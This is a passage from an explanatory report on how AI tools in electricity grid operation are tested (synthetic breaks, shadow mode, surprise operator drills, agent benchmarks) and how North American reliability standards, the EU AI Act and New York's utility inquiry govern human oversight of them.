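Designers can simulate only the breaks they can imagine, which may not include the worst ones. Zhao and colleagues reply that a synthetic event is realistic if it has the right structure, even if it never happened, and that real failures are too rare to cover the possibilities. They point out that developers of self-driving cars routinely test on generated scenarios.

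This is convincing for known kinds of break, but someone still has to think of a break's structure before testing for it. If engineers had tested Spain's automatic load shedding only on simulated generation shortages, it would have passed and still made the high voltage worse in April 2025.

Running more simulated tests doesn't show how the system will handle breaks the simulator can't produce. Suppose that 70% of future breaks resemble those it can produce, and that the system detects all of these. It could still miss the other 30%, even after a million successful tests. Nobody knows the real share, so a figure like "99% of synthetic breaks detected" is a poor guide to whether the system will detect the next real one.

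Testers can still reduce the gap by simulating the effects of a break, even if they can't imagine its cause. In 2019, a tester who simulated Saturday demand on every weekday would have prepared for a lockdown without thinking of a pandemic. Testers can also use a program to search for the most damaging disturbances, which degraded the grid agent's performance in the European experiment far more than random ones did.

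Designers can also leave one whole kind of break out of development and use it only for testing. If a system catches 95% of the breaks of the kinds they worked on but only 40% of the kind they left out, its success rate on a new kind is probably closer to 40%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which testers publish the types of setting but keep some combinations secret so that developers can't tune their models to the test.

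### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system receives live data and makes decisions, but nobody acts on them. Engineers can check its record for when it would have asked for help and compare that with what the operators did. Because the data are live, nobody can know the right answers in advance, and they arrive with real delays and gaps.

Forecasting contests have come close to shadow-mode testing. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants submitted day-ahead forecasts and market bids every day for three months in 2024, for 3,600 MW of British wind and solar farms. In the 2021 contest, when a team missed a day, the organisers filled in the benchmark's forecast, which was good enough that it could have helped the team unfairly. In shadow mode, a missing answer should count as a failure,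 because a control room would have had no answer either.

The main weakness of shadow mode is that a trial may not include a break. If breaks come at random at New England's rate, a three-month trial has about a 26% chance of including one, and a full-year trial has about a 71% chance. Shadow mode is therefore better for counting false handovers than for measuring detection delay.

It also can't show the consequences of a decision such as switching a line, so engineers have to work those out in a simulator.

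The trial should include every program between the system and the operator's screen. AEMO's parallel run in 2022 tested the dispatch engine, but the next fault was in another program. The trial should also be repeated for every upgrade.

### Unannounced drills

None of these tests shows whether a person can take over. To test that, operators have to work on a simulator without knowing when, or whether, the automation will fail, because an operator who knows the exercise is about bad forecasts will watch the forecast closely. A better drill is a series of ordinary shifts, with a failure in only a few of them. Some failures should come with a correct warning and some with none, and a few warnings should be false. The drill should continue until the operator has decided whether to return control to the software.

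After one hidden failure, an operator will probably be on guard for the next, so each person provides only one fully fair trial. Even if all eight of TenneT's senior operators noticed a piece of bad advice, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 31%.

The slowest response times matter more than the average. In the earlier gas turbine example, the operator had ten minutes to decide. If operators took seven minutes on average but one in five needed twelve, the warning would come too late for the slower operators, and engineers would have to lower its threshold so that it came sooner.

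Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe how to measure such trials. At PNNL, they used a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads if a piece of equipment fails. They timed how long the operator took to carry out a plan, and added up both the changes the operator made, such as switching equipment or moving generation, and how far the grid was outside its limits. With these measures, researchers can identify an operator who acts quickly but makes the situation worse. They also used questionnaires on trust and workload and a chest sensor, because the intervals between heartbeats vary less under mental strain. The pilot had one participant, so it tested the method and can't show how well operators cope in general.

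### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

System operators check their models, but mostly against ordinary conditions or after the event. PJM's daily backcast, for example, can show that a load model was wrong, but only once the day is over. ERCOT's tools for forecasting battery charge and large flexible demand average the results of seven machine-learning models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the errors of individual models, but it won't help much if all seven were trained on the same mild winters. A separate model for extremes is sensible, though switching between models adds another handover to test. ERCOT also describes much of its accumulated data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, which is a problem for replays because they need a record of exactly what information was available on each past day.

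NERC's training standard, PER-005-2, requires organisations responsible for the most critical network limits to give operators emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. It doesn't require that training to include surprise failures of forecasting or AI tools, so each organisation decides whether its operators practise handling them.

Published tests of AI agents have become much more demanding, but they cover grid studies more than live operation. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) combines eight published benchmarks into 519 tasks, on networks of up to 9,241 connection points. Grid Studio, an agent from the authors' company, scored 99.9%, while the best language model without tools scored 40.8%.

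The way they graded the agents would be useful in a control room. Half the score depended on a strict pass, which required a correct answer and a record showing that the agent had run the right study on the right state of the grid. Without the record, an agent could pass by getting the right number from memory or by luck. One of the eight benchmarks, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), penalises agents for claims they haven't validated. It can also score an operator working with an assistant under the same rules as an agent working alone.

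Only seven of the 519 tasks involve choosing how to switch lines after two outages. Grid Studio got all seven right, which by the formula above still allows a miss rate of up to 35%. No task requires a chain of studies, and the scores don't measure whether an agent hands over to a person when it should.

There is no agreed standard test for deference yet. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed power systems, vehicles and robots, computing, and communication networks, and found that all four fields lacked adequate human oversight and standardised tests of trustworthiness. Picault and Goubet have connected language models to grid simulation software as a testbed and outlined how to evaluate them, but they still list reliability and trust among the open problems.

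Such a testbed could easily include a broken measurement. The tester would give the agent a network model that shows a tripped line as still in service, along with a power reading that contradicts the model. The tester would then see whether the agent stops to ask or trusts the model, as MISO's staff did in 2003.

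## What do the rules require?

System operators can choose whether to run most of the tests described above, but they have less freedom over who is in charge. In North America, mandatory standards make the organisations that run the grid responsible for its reliability whatever their software recommends, and power plants must obey these organisations' commands. In the European Union, the AI Act will require from December 2027 that people can override certain AI systems, but this may not cover load forecasts.

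### Who is in charge in North America

NERC's reliability standards become binding in the United States when FERC approves them, with fines for breaking them. TOP-001-6, which covers real-time operation, requires organisations that run a transmission network or balance supply and demand to act to keep their area reliable, either directly or by issuing an "Operating Instruction". A plant owner must carry out the instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment or legal requirement, in which case it must report that it can't comply. IRO-001-4 puts the same duty to act on reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wider area.

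Neither duty has an exception for decisions made by software. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command from operating personnel. An operator's phone call to a plant clearly qualifies, but a dispatch signal that no person approved may not. If the call and the signal conflict, the plant's clearest duty is to follow the operator.

The standard does not expressly allow an individual operator to overrule a program. It puts the duty on the organisation, which acts through its staff. In a petition about training, NERC described operators as having "primary responsibility" for real-time operation. The only authority that TOP-001-6 expressly requires organisations to give their operators is over planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control tools. An operator could use that authority to refuse a software upgrade the night before a storm.

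Another standard, PER-003, requires certified people in the control room's real-time positions, so a grid company can't legally leave those positions empty, however good its software is.

The training rules are older than most of the AI tools in question. FERC approved the current standard in 2014, in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard*. Organisations must list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train operators for them and verify that each operator can do them. NERC's *PER-005-2* also requires them to evaluate the training programme every calendar year. When a task on the list changes, they have six months to verify their operators' abilities again. A company that introduces an AI dispatch tool in December could therefore go all winter without checking that its operators can work with it.

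The simulator requirement mentioned earlier is narrower. As Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote it, it also covers organisations with protection systems or operating guides for keeping within the most critical network limits, but any organisation it doesn't cover can train for emergencies without a simulator.

### When a tool stops, and when it is wrong

Under TOP-001-6, a transmission organisation must ensure that someone assesses the condition of its network at least every 30 minutes, even if the usual software is down. Missing four half-hour periods in a day counts as a violation of the highest severity. In August 2003, MISO's state estimator gave no usable results for about two and a half hours after 13:00, or five half-hour periods in a row. MISO was a reliability coordinator, and a separate standard now sets the same 30-minute limit for that role.

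Organisations also have to tell their reliability coordinator and affected neighbours about any unplanned outage of monitoring or control tools that lasts 30 minutes or more. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14 that day, so the outage would have reached this limit at 14:44, 21 minutes before the first major line tripped. If AEP had known that FirstEnergy's alarms had failed, it might have trusted its own evidence about the line the two companies shared. But FirstEnergy's operators didn't know about the failure, so they couldn't have reported it.

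NERC later closed that gap with two standards. IRO-018-1 requires reliability coordinators to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, and TOP-010-1 extends this to the organisations that run and balance the grid. NERC listed the report on the 2003 blackout among the documents it considered in writing them.

These rules work best when a tool stops working. A forecasting tool that predicts load 10% too low is still running, so nobody has an outage to report. TOP-010-1 requires organisations to judge the quality of their real-time data and show operators the result, but only for data used to monitor and assess the grid in real time, which excludes day-ahead forecasts.

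The closest rule for forecasts is TOP-002-5, which NERC wrote after Winter Storm Uri. It requires balancing organisations to have a process for identifying extreme cold, setting a suitable reserve margin and making an hourly forecast five days ahead. This requirement covers extreme cold but not other breaks from past conditions, such as a lockdown.

In its 2024 white paper on AI, NERC recommends that automation defer to a person when its inputs are outside their valid range, but companies are not required to follow this guidance.

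### When is grid AI high-risk in Europe?

The AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Those listed in Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as a water pressure monitor.

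A load forecast that feeds unit commitment is meant for planning, so it has no obvious safety function. But if it is thousands of megawatts too low before a storm, slow-starting plants may stay off, operators may have to disconnect customers, and people can die in unheated homes. That seems to meet the second half of the definition. A system operator could reply that a forecast doesn't protect anything directly, that reserve and operators are there to keep a bad forecast from causing a power cut, and that no grid can run without a forecast. The recital supports the system operator's position, but recitals don't override the definition, so the question remains open.

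The prediction interval is harder to exclude because, if the system operator uses it to set reserve, it affects how well the grid can withstand a failure. The program could then be a safety component because of its interval, even if its central forecast would not make it one.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider has to document its reasons for claiming the exemption. A forecast looks like preparatory work as long as operators really review it, but on days when nobody changes it, it largely determines which plants start.

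A learned controller that switches lines to prevent overloads is much more likely to be high-risk. It directly protects equipment, the grid could run without it, and one wrong action could help cause a blackout. A controller that switches lines only to save money has no safety function, but its failure could do the same damage, so it would probably be high-risk too.

Automation that only follows rules written by people isn't AI under the Act. The Act therefore wouldn't cover Spain's overvoltage relays, which helped cause the 2025 collapse, or a reactor that connects automatically at a fixed voltage.

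### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and where it is used. The table applies the article's main requirements to the two cases, assuming that the forecast counts as high-risk.

| People must be able to | Load forecast | Switching controller |
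|---|---|---|
| Understand its limits and notice anomalies | See when tomorrow's weather is outside the training data | Compare the predicted effect of each action with measurements |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Write down their own estimate of the peak first | Practise on drills that include bad actions |
| Interpret its output | See the prediction interval and recent errors | See which lines or voltages an action is meant to help |
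| Disregard or reverse its output | Change the forecast before plants are committed | Block an action or switch the line back |
| Stop it safely | Change to a fallback forecast | Change to fixed rules that engineers have tested |

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. That matters for the controller, because in Spain voltage rose for only 57 seconds before the first large transformer tripped. Stopping the controller safely is harder, because an operator who halts it halfway through a sequence of switching actions could leave the grid in a worse state than before the sequence began.

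Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Students in Skitka's study knew their aid could be wrong and still relied on it too much. The Act also requires companies using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 is mainly about a person's ability to intervene. It doesn't expressly require the system to recognise unfamiliar conditions and hand over control by itself. A forecasting system with a clear display and a working override could satisfy much of the article and still give operators no warning on the first morning of a lockdown.

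### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

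Under the amended Article 113, the rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That date also covers critical infrastructure, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported when negotiators reached their deal in May.

Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives a second date, 2 August 2028, for AI "embedded as safety components" in products that EU safety laws cover. A grid controller may well be a safety component, but the 2027 date applies unless the controller is built into such a product.

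Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use before the new rules apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. A forecasting model that a company installs in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Routine retraining on new data probably doesn't change a model's design, but replacing a GAM with a neural network almost certainly would.

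### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations. So far this is a request for information, though Walton (2026) called it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file an inventory. They must also state whether each model is generative AI or older machine learning, and report again every six months, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

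Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission also asked for the utilities' policies and procedures, and will compare them with common frameworks for governing AI. The dangers it listed included hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Brittleness is the closest of these to a break from past conditions, since a brittle model works until conditions change.

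The commission defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. A load forecast clearly fits, whether or not it relates to safety, and even automatic generation control might. But the order applies to utilities, and the state's day-ahead forecast and plant commitments come from NYISO, which FERC regulates. The inventory could therefore fully describe Con Edison's AI inspections and omit the forecast that matters most to the state's supply.

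In an October trade press article, one expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, its actions or the reasons for them. This was the expert's opinion, not a finding of New York's inquiry, whose first reports weren't yet due. It is plausible, though, because existing record-keeping rules don't require that much detail.

### What a log has to hold

TOP-001-6 requires companies to keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days, and evidence of their half-hourly assessments for 30 days, unless an investigator asks them to keep it longer. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. These periods are too short for a slow failure. At ERCOT, faulty input data could go unnoticed for more than six months, and by then a company could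 have legally deleted the earliest evidence.

The log's contents matter more. In the earlier handover example, demand rose above the forecast at 17:00 and the software issued an instruction for the operator to start a gas turbine by 17:20. Suppose the operator started it at 17:14 and the evening still ended in a shortage. The table shows what an investigator would need from the log.

| Question | What the log should hold | Example |
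|---|---|---|
| What data did the software have? | Every input as it arrived, including readings that someone corrected later | Demand at 17:10, 100 MW above forecast |
| Which version was running? | The program, its settings and the end date of its training data | Warning set at a third of AGC's capacity |
| What did it calculate? | Forecast, interval, alarm level and recommended action | AGC runs out at 17:30 |
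| What did the operator see? | The message as displayed and the time it appeared | Message on screen at 17:10 |
| What did the operator decide? | The reply, any change to the forecast, and a short reason | Turbine 2 ordered at 17:14 |
| Who was in control? | Each transfer of authority and every command from either side | Turbine 2 under the operator from 17:14 |
| When did control return? | The grid's state, the checks passed and the person who agreed | Cause confirmed as gone before AGC resumes |

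The times have to come from synchronised clocks. If the demand meter's clock were five minutes fast, the 17:10 reading would appear in the log at 17:15, after the operator had ordered the turbine. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had this problem with records from many companies.

A good check is to rerun the program from its log and see whether it gives the same output. A matching output wouldn't explain why a neural network predicted 12,000 MW, but engineers could change one input at a time to find out which one mattered. Storage is no obstacle for a forecast, since a program that ran every five minutes and logged 10 megabytes each time would fill about one terabyte a year.

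### Does deference need its own rules?

The existing duties have the advantage of covering every kind of automation. A balancing organisation must keep its area reliable whether its dispatch comes from a neural network, a fixed formula or a person with a spreadsheet. This general duty also covers the relays in Spain, which the AI Act would not. Detailed rules can become a hazard when conditions change. Australia's price cap made its 2022 shortage worse, and a law that fixed the forecast error at which software must hand control to operators could cause dozens of handovers during a storm. There is also too little evidence from past breaks to choose that threshold well.

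Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel argued the opposite in October 2026, when they asked their state's regulator for a review like New York's. The review would cover load forecasting and grid operations and require utilities to report the level of human oversight for each AI system. According to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*, they argued that companies were adopting AI faster than anyone could control its risks, and cited recent California wildfires that grew ten times larger than a utility's AI had forecast. But one bad forecast doesn't show that a new rule would have helped, and much of the petition concerns privacy and cybersecurity.

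The 2003 failure in Ohio is a better argument for specific rules. A duty to act doesn't help operators who don't know anything is wrong, so NERC added a narrow requirement to tell them when their alarms fail. A similar rule for forecasts could require companies to notify operators when tomorrow's inputs are outside the training data, when forecasts have been consistently too high or too low for days, or when the program that checks for these problems has stopped. Each company could set its own thresholds, as long as it wrote them down and kept the log.

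The rule could also include a cautious default for when models disagree. TOP-001-6 already has one for network limits, requiring the organisation to operate to the stricter limit when two differ. The equivalent for forecasts would be to plan reserve for the highest credible forecast until an operator decides otherwise. That would cost money on days when that forecast is too high, so it makes more sense for a few days of extreme weather than for the whole year.
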